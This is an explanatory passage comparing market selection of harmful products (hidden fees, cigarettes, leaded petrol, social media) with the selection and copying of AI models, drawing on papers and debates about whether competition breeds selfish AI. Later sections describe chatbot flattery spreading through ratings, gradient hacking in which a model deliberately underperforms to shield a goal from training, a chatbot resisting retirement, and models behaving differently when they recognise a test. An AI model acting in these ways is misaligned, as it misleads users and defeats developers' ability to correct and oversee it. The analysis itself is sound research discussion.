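Customers may also overlook part of the cost. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006), a hotel room costs $100 to provide. The hotel advertises it for $80 and makes another $20 from parking, phone calls and other extras that guests did not think about when they booked. An honest rival could charge $100, include the extras and warn everyone about the first hotel's fees. But a guest who heeds the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, which is an inconvenience worth about $10. The total of about $90 is still less than the honest hotel's price, so the honest hotel wins no customers and has no reason to issue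 the warning.

The inattentive guest in this example pays $100 for a $100 room, because competition has pushed the advertised price down. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) shows that customers can lose much more when the advertised price cannot fall any further. To illustrate the paper's model with invented numbers, suppose a free app is worth $3 to each user and costs its maker $5 per user to supply. The maker collects $10 per user in charges that users do not foresee. Each user ends up $7 worse off, and the maker earns $5 per user.

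Rivals can't undercut a price of zero, since paying people to sign up would attract some who take the money and never use the app. No firm can gain by exposing the hidden charges, however many firms there are, because people who understood them would pay at most $3 in total for an app that costs $5 to supply.

The result changes if the app is worth $6. An honest firm could then expose the others' hidden charges, price its app just under $6, win every user and make nearly $1 on each. If six equal firms all hide their charges, each makes $5 on a sixth of the users, or about 83 cents for every user in the market, so any one of them would earn more by being honest. In this model, competition among enough firms exposes hidden charges only on products that are worth more than they cost.

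*Exploitative Innovation* (2016), by the same economists, examines what firms would choose to invent. If one firm finds a way to raise the hidden charge from $10 to $12, it gains $2 per user even if every rival copies the trick, because the app is already free and competition can't push its price any lower. If the firm instead makes the app worth $2 more to users and every rival copies the improvement, it gains nothing.

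These are theoretical models, but real customers do overlook costs. Gabaix and Laibson cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although ink costs ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. The models fit some harms better than others. A hidden fee is income for the firm, whereas a tobacco company earns nothing from a smoker's lung cancer and eventually loses a customer. Such a harm can persist if it comes too late to affect sales, or if the feature that causes it also keeps people buying.

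### Aviation and nuclear power

Commercial flying is the best case for the view that harmful technologies get better or disappear. Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. Between 2018 and 2022, the risk was roughly 39 times smaller, at about one death for every 13.7 million boardings.

Boudry and Friederich use this record to argue that competition need not make a technology more dangerous. They say passengers care most about safety, so an airline that neglects safety risks its reputation and perhaps its existence. They give the example of Pan Am. The 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But Pan Am was already financially weak. It had sold its Pacific routes in the mid-1980s to raise money, so its collapse doesn't clearly show that passengers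 punish unsafe airlines.

Passengers cannot inspect an engine or read a maintenance log, which is the problem Akerlof described. Governments do much of the checking for them by certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and publishing the causes of crashes. The United States created its Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Until 1978 the government also controlled fares and routes, so a good part of the improvement in safety came while airlines could hardly compete on price. Flying kept getting safer after the controls ended, which supports Boudry and Friederich's more modest point that competition and safety can go together.

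Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and kill their crews. Even so, they do not always act on the first warning. Boeing left out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, but airlines kept flying the plane. After a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded it within days.

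Nuclear power is Boudry and Friederich's other example. It became one of the safest sources of electricity per unit produced, even counting its accidents, although early critics expected competition between power companies to erode safety. Common estimates put coal at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear at well under 0.1. Regulators could concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. Consumer choice did not bring about this safety record, since few people can choose which power station supplies them.

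Nuclear power's safety did not help it displace coal either. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17.5% in 1996 to about 9% in 2023, when coal still supplied about 35%. High construction costs and fear of accidents held nuclear power back, and Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who blame excessive safety rules. Coal plant operators seldom pay for the deaths their smoke causes. Nuclear power therefore shows that a dangerous technology can become safer and still be outsold by a far deadlier competitor.

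### Cigarettes

American adults smoked an average of about 54 cigarettes each in 1900 and more than 4,300 in 1963. Lung cancer usually develops decades after a person starts smoking, so cigarettes spread for half a century before the damage was clear. Studies in Britain and the United States firmly linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the conclusion in 1964. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023.

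Smokers responded to the bad news by wanting safer cigarettes, and companies at first sold them ones that only seemed safer. Filter cigarettes went from about 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half in 1960. Smokers could not tell whether a filter protected them, and the filter in one popular brand, Kent, contained asbestos for several years in the 1950s. Later "light" cigarettes scored well on testing machines, but smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply or smoking more.

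Competition between cigarette brands could hardly have reduced the harm, because selection needs variation and every brand burned tobacco. With no safe cigarette to switch to, smokers had to quit to avoid the harm, and nicotine made quitting hard. In 2022 about two thirds of American smokers wanted to quit and about half tried, but fewer than one in ten succeeded. Of all these products, the cigarette most resembles a selfish genetic element, because its addictiveness both harms the smoker and sells more cigarettes.

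Millions of smokers quit once they knew the risk, so buyers' choices explain part of the decline in smoking. Governments also paid for much of the research and publicity, required warnings, raised taxes and restricted smoking indoors. The United States banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio in 1971. These measures overlapped for decades, so it is hard to separate their effects. Tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year worldwide.

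### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. It went on sale in 1923. The first signs of harm appeared among the workers who made it. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. The makers suspended sales in 1925, then resumed them in 1926 after a government committee found no good grounds for a ban.

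The harm to the public was less visible. Small amounts of lead damage children's brains without causing an obvious illness, and parents could not trace a child's difficulties to a particular filling station. For decades the leading US medical authority on the subject was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked on behalf of the lead industry and defended the additive. When the British chemist Derek Bryce-Smith warned of its dangers, the industry and other academics dismissed his concerns.

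Even a well-informed driver had little reason to switch to unleaded petrol. In a city with 100,000 cars, one driver's switch would remove about a hundred-thousandth of the traffic lead that his own children breathed. He would bear the whole cost, and nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

Governments ended the use of leaded petrol in cars, at first partly to protect catalytic converters. New American cars needed these devices to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins them, so US regulators required most filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974. As lead disappeared from petrol and food cans, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. In Britain, a royal commission recommended unleaded petrol in April 1983, after a public campaign, and the government accepted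 within half an hour. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel.

### Social media as a collective trap

When people quit social media, their friends may stay on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how much this matters to American college students. The final samples in their 2023 experiments included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

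The economists first asked how much money each student would need to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would generate an offer. A student picked for the study would be paid that amount to give up the app if it was more than they had asked for, and would otherwise keep the app. Asking for too much could make a student miss a good offer but could not raise the payment. TikTok users asked for $55 on average and Instagram users for $47, which by the usual economic measure means they benefit from the apps.

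The second question was how much they would need to be paid to leave if all the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to do so. The averages dropped to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Last, the economists asked students how much they valued having all participating students, themselves included, leave together. TikTok users were willing to pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay something, as would 46% of Instagram users.

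The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus used the app. Quitting while everyone else stayed would leave this user another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. Staying is therefore the better choice for each student, although the average student would prefer that everyone left.

In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the economists report why users kept using an app they wished their whole network would leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone was to leave TikTok than if only they left.

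Bursztyn and Handel's team ran the same experiment with map apps to check whether students disliked technology companies or had misunderstood the questions. Students put a large positive value on keeping map apps for everyone.

The share of users who feel trapped is less certain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of participants. The TikTok results also depend on the question. 60% of users would pay for a shared four-week break, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without the app, which is a stronger wish. The experiment gives good evidence that many students feel trapped, but it can't establish that social media harms its users on balance.

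If people use a product partly because going without it is unpleasant, a company can profit from harm in an unusual way, by making things more unpleasant for non-users so that more of them join. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which marks out people who don't own an iPhone by showing messages from Android phones in green instead of blue.

Social media is not in decline. The policy brief reports 5.24 billion users in late 2025, who typically spend more than two hours a day on the platforms. Some governments have begun to intervene. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms.

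### When markets removed harm

| Technology | When harm became clear | Who bore it | Could one person leave alone? | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | At each crash | Passengers, crews and airlines | Yes | Regulation, crash investigations and airlines' own interest in safety |
| Cigarettes | After decades | Mostly smokers | Yes, but addiction made it hard | Medical evidence, quitting, taxes and restrictions |
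| Leaded petrol | Within two years in factories, after decades for the public | Everyone, especially children | No, because others' exhaust remained | Government limits and bans |
| Social media | Still disputed | Users and people left out | Yes, at a social cost | No clear decline so far |

Market pressure worked best in aviation, where the harm was sudden, fell on customers and could be traced to a particular airline or aircraft. Passengers could switch to safer aircraft and better-run airlines without waiting for anyone else, and crashes also cost the airline money. The harm from cigarettes came late, and every brand caused it. Buyers of leaded petrol bore almost none of the harm their own purchases caused. Social media users can leave, but many would benefit only if their friends left too.

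Boudry and Friederich claim only that competition can coexist with safety when customers want safety and when regulation and liability law are strict. Aviation and nuclear power fit that claim. So do tobacco and leaded petrol, whose makers also competed for customers but for decades faced no strong rules. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles 72 years after the deaths at the New Jersey refinery. The successes in aviation and nuclear power are therefore weak evidence of what markets do when governments are slow to act.

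## What is copied in AI, and who does the selecting?

It is harder to say what is copied in AI, and who carries the copies, than it is with cigarettes, where a company copies a product and the smoker bears most of the harm. An AI developer runs one chatbot on thousands of machines, rivals imitate the developer's training methods, and users share instructions that change how the chatbot talks. Whether the comparison with genes suggests that selection weeds out harmful systems or favors them depends on which of these is treated as the gene and whose welfare is treated as the host's.

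### Matching genes and hosts to AI

At least five kinds of things are copied in AI. Computers can make exact copies of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A single behavior, such as flattering the user, can pass from one model to another when developers train the new model on text the old one produced. Engineers copy training methods from published papers and former employers. Users share prompts, which are written instructions to a model, including personas that tell it what character to play. Companies also imitate each other's products, and can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name.

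The table takes flattery as an example.

| Thing copied | What makes more copies of it | How flattery affects its copying |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | People run the model or build on it | Helps if people pick models that praise them |
| Behavior | Training rewards it, or developers train new models on text that contains it | Flattery is itself the thing copied, and spreads if raters like it |
| Training method | Engineers adopt it | Little direct effect, because flattery is a by-product they may not notice |
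| Prompt or persona | Users share it | Helps if users enjoy the persona |
| Product | Customers subscribe and stay | Helps with customers who want praise, hurts with those who need accurate answers |

If a company catches its model flattering people, it may retire the weights and stop copying them. Flattery then has the same effect on those weights as a deleterious mutation has on a gene. But if the company trains the replacement the same way, on ratings from people who enjoy praise, the replacement will probably flatter them too.

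The host is just as hard to identify. In biology, the host both suffers the harm and passes on the element, but in AI these may be different people or companies. Suppose a chatbot tells a restaurant manager that a poor expansion plan is brilliant. The manager is the user, the restaurant chain that pays for the subscription is the buyer, and the company that trained the chatbot is the developer. The manager enjoys the praise but may lose their job over the plan. The chain loses money and has good reason to cancel, if anyone connects the loss to the chatbot. The developer gains as long as the subscription continues. Flattery is therefore a beneficial mutation if the developer is the host, at least until customers leave or sue, but it looks more like a selfish genetic element if the user is the host, because it can spread while the user does worse.

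Chatbots differ from the *t* haplotype in how they are copied. A mouse passes the haplotype to its young, so anything that reduces the mouse's litters also reduces the haplotype's copies, and the formula for drive counts the host's whole loss against the driver. A chatbot's user does not reproduce the chatbot, so the user's losses reduce its copying only if somebody acts on them. Suppose a harmful habit would make a fully informed user 30% less likely to keep a chatbot, but only one user in ten recognizes the harm. The habit then reduces the number who stay by about 3%, and it can spread if it attracts slightly more new users than it drives away.

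### Inheritance among two million open models

The largest body of evidence on inheritance in AI comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models and built family trees wherever a developer had named the model that theirs came from.

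Developers can derive a new model from an existing one by training it further (fine-tuning), storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines, or attaching a small set of extra weights. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members over five generations. Of the 18 models derived directly from the original, only two had further models derived from them, and both were fine-tuned. Some other families reached nearly 40 generations.

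Which model is most successful depends on how success is measured. The most downloaded model on the site detects explicit images, but FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, has the most models derived directly from it.

Laufer and colleagues compared models using their published labels instead of DNA. These labels include a model's license, languages and task. They counted the terms in each model's labels, gave rare terms more weight, and measured how closely pairs of models matched. Pairs from the same family were much more alike than random pairs.

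However, siblings were more alike than parent and child, the reverse of what random mutation would produce. If each child independently kept 85% of its parent's traits and changed the rest at random, parent and child would share about 85% of their traits, but two siblings would share only about 72% (0.85 × 0.85). Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same direction.

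Licenses changed in 15% of the 320,065 cases of inheritance that the study recorded, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering of the 20 most common licenses, broadly from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma license, for example, forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the terms as well. The most common replacements for it were licenses with no such limits, and some developers may have broken the original terms by switching.

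Model cards, which describe a model's uses and risks, also got shorter. A parent's card was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated".

Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to pressures from the market and developers' habits. But they measured changes between parent and child, which biologists would call biased mutation. They did not test whether models with permissive licenses had more offspring, which would be selection.

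Biased mutation can outweigh selection if it is fast enough. Suppose developers removed a safety feature from 15% of derived models in each generation, the same rate at which licenses changed, and nobody restored it. The feature would eventually disappear unless models without it left at least 15% fewer copies than models with it.

Nobody can estimate such a rate from the Hugging Face data, because labels and documents reveal little about how a model behaves. For example, a developer can change a license without changing the weights. The study is good evidence that people alter open models quickly and in similar directions, but weak evidence on whether harmful behavior passes from one model to the next.

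### Does competition breed selfish AI?

The fullest argument that evolution will make AI selfish comes from a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It runs as follows:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the systems that perform best, even at the expense of safety.
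3. Selection under such competition favors systems that increase their own copying at the expense of others.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones.

Few people deny the first premise. Hendrycks's argument for heredity requires only some similarity between successive systems, and developers create that even when they train a model from scratch, because they reuse designs and datasets. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but consider AI a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix, and engineers make large, planned changes, whereas changes in nature are mostly small and random. The Hugging Face families fit that description because they changed fast and in common directions.

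Hendrycks supports the claim about competition with the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of the 1990s. Developers later turned to neural networks, which can do far more but even their makers do not fully understand them. He also imagines businesses that give their AI systems different limits. A system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it should make more money and attract imitators.

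The history is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence about harm, since a system that nobody fully understands can still serve its users well.

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the step from selection to selfishness. They think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but the selfishness of wild animals comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding.

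Boudry and Friederich call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction and feral if they have escaped that control. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates, while AI systems count as domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger.

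Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply in an appendix. He argues that developers who are nominally in control must still choose whatever keeps them competitive, so nearly all industrial AI development can count as natural selection. This weakens the comparison with dogs but does not refute it, because competition will push developers toward obedient systems if customers reward obedience.

The dispute then depends on what customers reward. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful among the traits that help a system spread. He expects selection for appearing useful to encourage sycophancy, because people who score a model's answers reward what they believe to be true, even when they are mistaken. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication can also produce harmful traits, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could select AI systems for being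 lethal.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry challenge the comparison with domestic animals in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argue that current trends are pushing AI toward the ecosystem scenario.

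One of their reasons is that developers share the selecting with users, hobbyists and competitors, who can easily copy and modify openly published models and keep the versions that suit them. Boudry replies that these people are still acting as breeders, however many of them there are. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the dog breeds and medieval crop varieties, and he thinks such variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all evolve the same selfish traits. The argument works for dogs because shepherds, hunters and owners of lapdogs wanted different animals, but it is less convincing for commercial chatbots if most companies want the same thing, such as customers who keep coming back.

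Another reason is that developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape human control, whereas farmers bred cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, predicts that this selection will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming harder to control. He is right that ability alone does not make a system try to escape. But a chess program only has to win at chess, while a chatbot that becomes better at conversation may also become better at persuading the people who judge it.

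The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for improving AI programs that write code. It takes one program from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version and tests that version on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are gradually getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry calls the Darwin Gödel Machine a case of breeding because people chose the tests.

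*Real-World Robot Evolution* classifies evolving robots by whether people help with reproduction and, separately, by whether people help with selection. Suppose a company's software automatically expands the use of whichever version of a chatbot keeps users talking longest. The company controls reproduction, so the chatbot is domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, but nobody has judged whether the winning version is good for its users.

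In July 2026, Boudry condensed his objections into a PNAS commentary. He accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's assessment of how close it is "overstated". They argued in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by what they do, without understanding how they work inside, and such tests can miss rare failures. For example, if a model gave disastrous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing it. A service that handled 100 million conversations would still give such advice about 1,000 times.

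In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals in this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but the results were mixed, and Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. Also, testing a potato doesn't change how poisonous it is, but an AI model may behave differently when it can recognize a test.

The rest of the exchange is mostly about how urgently to act. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that the principle neglects what people lose by forgoing a technology, and blames it for needless deaths from air pollution in countries that avoided nuclear power. He still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-copying AI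 agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls, because regulators cannot use the distinction between breeding and an ecosystem without them.

### When breeders select for harm

Human control of reproduction does not protect users if the breeder profits from a trait that harms them. Cannabis growers decide which plants reproduce, and they have bred them for more THC, the main intoxicating chemical. Strong varieties can sell well even if they harm the people who smoke them most. Müller and colleagues use cannabis and sugar beet to ask "who was controlling whom" in domestication.

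Boudry blames addictive AI, like cigarettes, on people's desire for profit, so he considers it misleading to call the product selfish. He compares doing so to claiming that poodle genes manipulate people who like fluffy dogs.

If a trait that harms users leads companies to make more copies of a system, the trait will spread, whether or not human motives are to blame. But those motives affect which harms are likely to last. A developer that controls copying can remove whatever damages its own business, so a chatbot that leaks its owner's secrets should not survive long. One that keeps lonely people talking all night might survive for years if it brings in money. A self-copying program that had escaped its developer could spread even if it harmed the developer's interests.

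Motives also affect which remedies are possible. A government can fine a company, unlike a virus, and the company can then change what it selects for.

Even so, human motives explain less than Boudry suggests, because selection by people often produces traits that nobody intended. Darwin called this unconscious selection, as opposed to the methodical selection of traits that breeders want. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* describes domestication as a product of both. *Grazing Allometry*, which compared three breeds of cattle, notes that breeders who select strictly for milk or meat unintentionally override other traits. For instance, if they ignore how well cattle digest fibrous plants, that ability declines.

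Flattery could arise in a similar way. A developer that selects for high ratings wants satisfied customers and may not want any false compliments, but these will become more common if customers rate them highly.

Boudry and Friederich's account allows for this. They find it useful to treat ideas and habits as selfish when people copy them without much conscious reflection, and their examples include addictions. By that standard, "selfish" suits a chatbot habit that spreads through ratings nobody examines closely, but it suits a cocker spaniel's floppy ears much less well, because people deliberately breed for them.

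### Selfish effects and selfish motives

Part of the disagreement comes from two uses of the word "selfish". Hendrycks applies it to behavior that increases a system's own copying, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. His examples include the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal may eat it and become the next host. He also counts technologies that make it harder for users to cut down on using them. When discussing AI agents, Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for those whose unconditional goals include their own survival or reproduction, whatever their designers want.

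A system can be selfish in one sense and not in the other. A flattering chatbot may gain copies without any goal of its own. A chatbot that tried to stop its developer from retiring it would be acting selfishly, but it would end up with fewer copies if this alarmed the developer into deleting it. Evidence that chatbots lack selfish goals is therefore weak evidence that harmful behavior will not spread.

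Boudry argues that deception in biology requires a stake in the outcome, though not a conscious one. A moth knows nothing about the false pattern on its wings, but if the pattern fools predators, the genes for it become more common. He sees no comparable feedback for a chatbot already in use. He quotes Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems struggling to survive. Drexler adds that one AI product may combine dozens of models that run briefly for particular tasks, with no lasting, unified entity behind them.

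This is a strong argument against assuming that AI products have a survival instinct. It is less reassuring about harmful behavior, because selfish genetic elements are also parts of a larger whole. One such element, a driver, can spread through a population of mice even though no mouse benefits from it. Similarly, if ratings favor parameters that produce flattery, flattery can become more common without any chatbot benefiting.

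In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. The news release from Szathmáry's institute cites the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects although it has no intelligence.

### Is gradient hacking like meiotic drive?

Some AI safety researchers worry about gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training. The name comes from gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Each step measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. A model that understood this might try to protect a goal its developers would want to remove. For instance, it could perform badly whenever the goal became weaker, so that weakening the goal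 appeared to increase the error.

Gradient hacking would distort inheritance much as meiotic drive does. A driver gets into more offspring without making the mouse healthier, and gradient hacking would preserve a goal without making the model better at its task. But a mutation can create a driver without foresight, whereas this kind of gradient hacking requires a model that already has a goal to protect and knows how its training works. Boudry and Friederich object on similar grounds to stories in which AI systems hide selfish aims from the people selecting them, arguing that these stories assume the selfishness they are supposed to explain.

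The mechanism also differs. A driver benefits from competition between two versions of a chromosome, each of which would normally reach half of the offspring. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights, so there is no rival version to displace and no half share to exceed. It also adjusts the weights that carry out the sabotage, and because deliberately bad performance increases the error, training will tend to weaken the sabotage. A model might do better to behave perfectly throughout training, which would leave no error to correct, but a driver does nothing comparable.

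An even larger difference is that AI models lack recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Developers usually copy a model's weights whole, so a harmful trait cannot move into other lines of descent as a driver does. If a hidden goal makes a model 10% less likely to be copied than its rivals, the number of copies with that goal falls by 10% relative to the rivals with each round of copying, however well the goal resists change inside the model. This limit applies only to traits that make a model less likely to be copied, so it does not hold back flattery that attracts customers and leads to more copying.

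Developers sometimes merge the weights of two or more models, which Laufer and colleagues compare to sexual reproduction. If a harmful behavior found in only one of two parents survived in more than half of the merged models, it would have an advantage much like drive. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other ways of deriving a model and left merges out of their analysis of inheritance, so their results cannot show whether any behavior has this advantage.

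Recombination also helps animals suppress drivers, because a suppressor can arise in one animal and spread separately from the driver. The weights in a neural network are copied together, so a weight that disables a harmful one is not copied more often than the rest. Suppression has to come from the training procedure or from people. Gradient descent can remove a harmful behavior if it increases the measured error. But if people give flattering answers higher scores, the same procedure will strengthen flattery, even if the model has no information about its own training.

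## What do mathematical models of AI selection predict?

A harmful habit such as flattery becomes more common under selection only if AI systems that have it tend to be copied more than those that don't. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that expresses this condition mathematically, and several recent models of AI selection build on it.

### The Price equation

The equation gives the change in the average amount of a trait from one generation to the next:

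change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait that each member of the population has, such as the harm an AI assistant does to its user, and z̄ is the average. Fitness, w, is the number of copies each member leaves, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov is covariance, which is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δz is how much the trait changes from a parent to its copies, and E is the average over all parents.

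Average harm rises if people copy harmful systems more than harmless ones, or if copies tend to be more harmful than the originals.

Suppose a harmless assistant has 80% of users and grows by 5% a month, while a harmful but more engaging one has 20% and grows by 15%. Let z be 1 for users of the harmful assistant and 0 for everyone else. Average fitness is 0.8 × 1.05 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 1.07. Because z is either 0 or 1, its covariance with fitness is the product of the two user shares and the difference in fitness: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.016. Dividing by 1.07 gives about 0.015, so the harmful assistant's share rises from 20% to 21.5% in the first month.

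At these growth rates, the harmful assistant has about 43% of users after a year and overtakes the harmless one in the sixteenth month. The harmless assistant's user numbers still grow by 80% in the first year, so its maker might not notice that its share of users is falling.

The result changes if harm drives users away and slows the harmful assistant's growth:

| Monthly growth of the harmful assistant | Its share of users after a year |
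|---|---|
| 15% | 43% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 0% | 12% |

In this example, the harmful assistant gains on its rival unless harm reduces its monthly growth by at least ten percentage points. Even if harm stops its growth altogether, about one user in eight still has the harmful assistant a year later.

Finding out which row of the table applies would require comparing versions that differ only in the harmful habit. Rival products are a poor comparison because the more engaging one may also be cheaper or better at its job. A company could remove the habit for some randomly chosen users and follow both groups for months, since some harms take that long to appear. It would need to measure harm separately from satisfaction, for example by checking whether the advice turned out to be right, because satisfied users may not know that they are worse off. It would also need to count new users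 as well as those who leave, because an assistant that loses 10% of its users every month still grows by 15% if new users add 25%.

The second term of the equation also needs measuring. If the developer's repairs made the harmful assistant harmless for about 7% of its users each month, they would cancel the advantage of its faster growth and hold the harmful share at 20%. At 9% a month, the harmful version would slowly disappear. A training method that introduced flattery into new versions would raise the harmful share.

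Selfish genetic elements also gain through this second term. If one animal in a hundred carries a single copy of the driver that reaches 95% of offspring and reduces its carrier's fitness by 30%, the driver makes up 0.5% of all copies of the gene. The first term, the carriers' lost offspring, lowers this share by about 0.15 percentage points. The second term, biased inheritance, raises it by about 0.32 points, so the driver ends the generation at about 0.67%.

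The Price equation is true of any population by definition, but it cannot predict much by itself because it only gives the change over one generation from that generation's figures. The one-year shares in the table also assume that growth rates stay constant, which they would not in a real market. Rivals might copy the engaging feature, or a scandal might send users elsewhere.

### Selection on a proxy

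Nobody can select directly for AI systems that benefit people, so developers and customers use a measurable proxy, such as a rating, a test score or time spent. If systems that score higher on the proxy leave more copies, the Price equation implies that selection changes every inherited trait according to its covariance with the score, whether or not anybody wanted that trait.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. In a small training step, the average amount of any feature in the answers changes by roughly the step size times the feature's covariance with the reward.

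Suppose a system's score is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at seeming useful, and that the two vary independently. Selecting for high scores improves both, each in proportion to its variance. If scores have a correlation of 0.8 with real usefulness, usefulness accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in scores. So about 64% of each gain in the average score is real improvement, and the rest comes from systems getting better at seeming useful. Users may still benefit overall, depending on how much harm comes from trusting systems that seem more useful than they are.

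The split holds only if the two qualities are independent. If the most useful systems were also the least inclined to create false impressions, and this link were strong enough, selecting for high scores would reduce false impressions. If both qualities depended on the same skill with language, false impressions would increase faster than they would if the qualities were independent.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states that training favors a pattern of thinking to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that causes the pattern to be selected. But a trait can also spread without causing its own selection, if it accompanies something that selection favors. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this hitchhiking and compares it to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who from 1959 bred silver foxes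 only for tameness and within a few generations had foxes with floppy ears and spotted coats.

Soubki and her or his colleagues' experiment is easiest to follow through one of its questions.

Experimenters gave small language models a sum, four possible answers and a remark that another person had suggested answer D. The reward depended only on whether the model picked the correct answer, and the experimenters varied how often the suggestion was right during training. They then tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions.

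Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, were unaffected. This fits the covariance between following hints and earning rewards. With four options, following a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, while following one that is right 50% of the time doubles the chance of a reward for a model that cannot do the sum. When Soubki and colleagues added up the covariances over all of training, the total came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that answers depend entirely on the hint.

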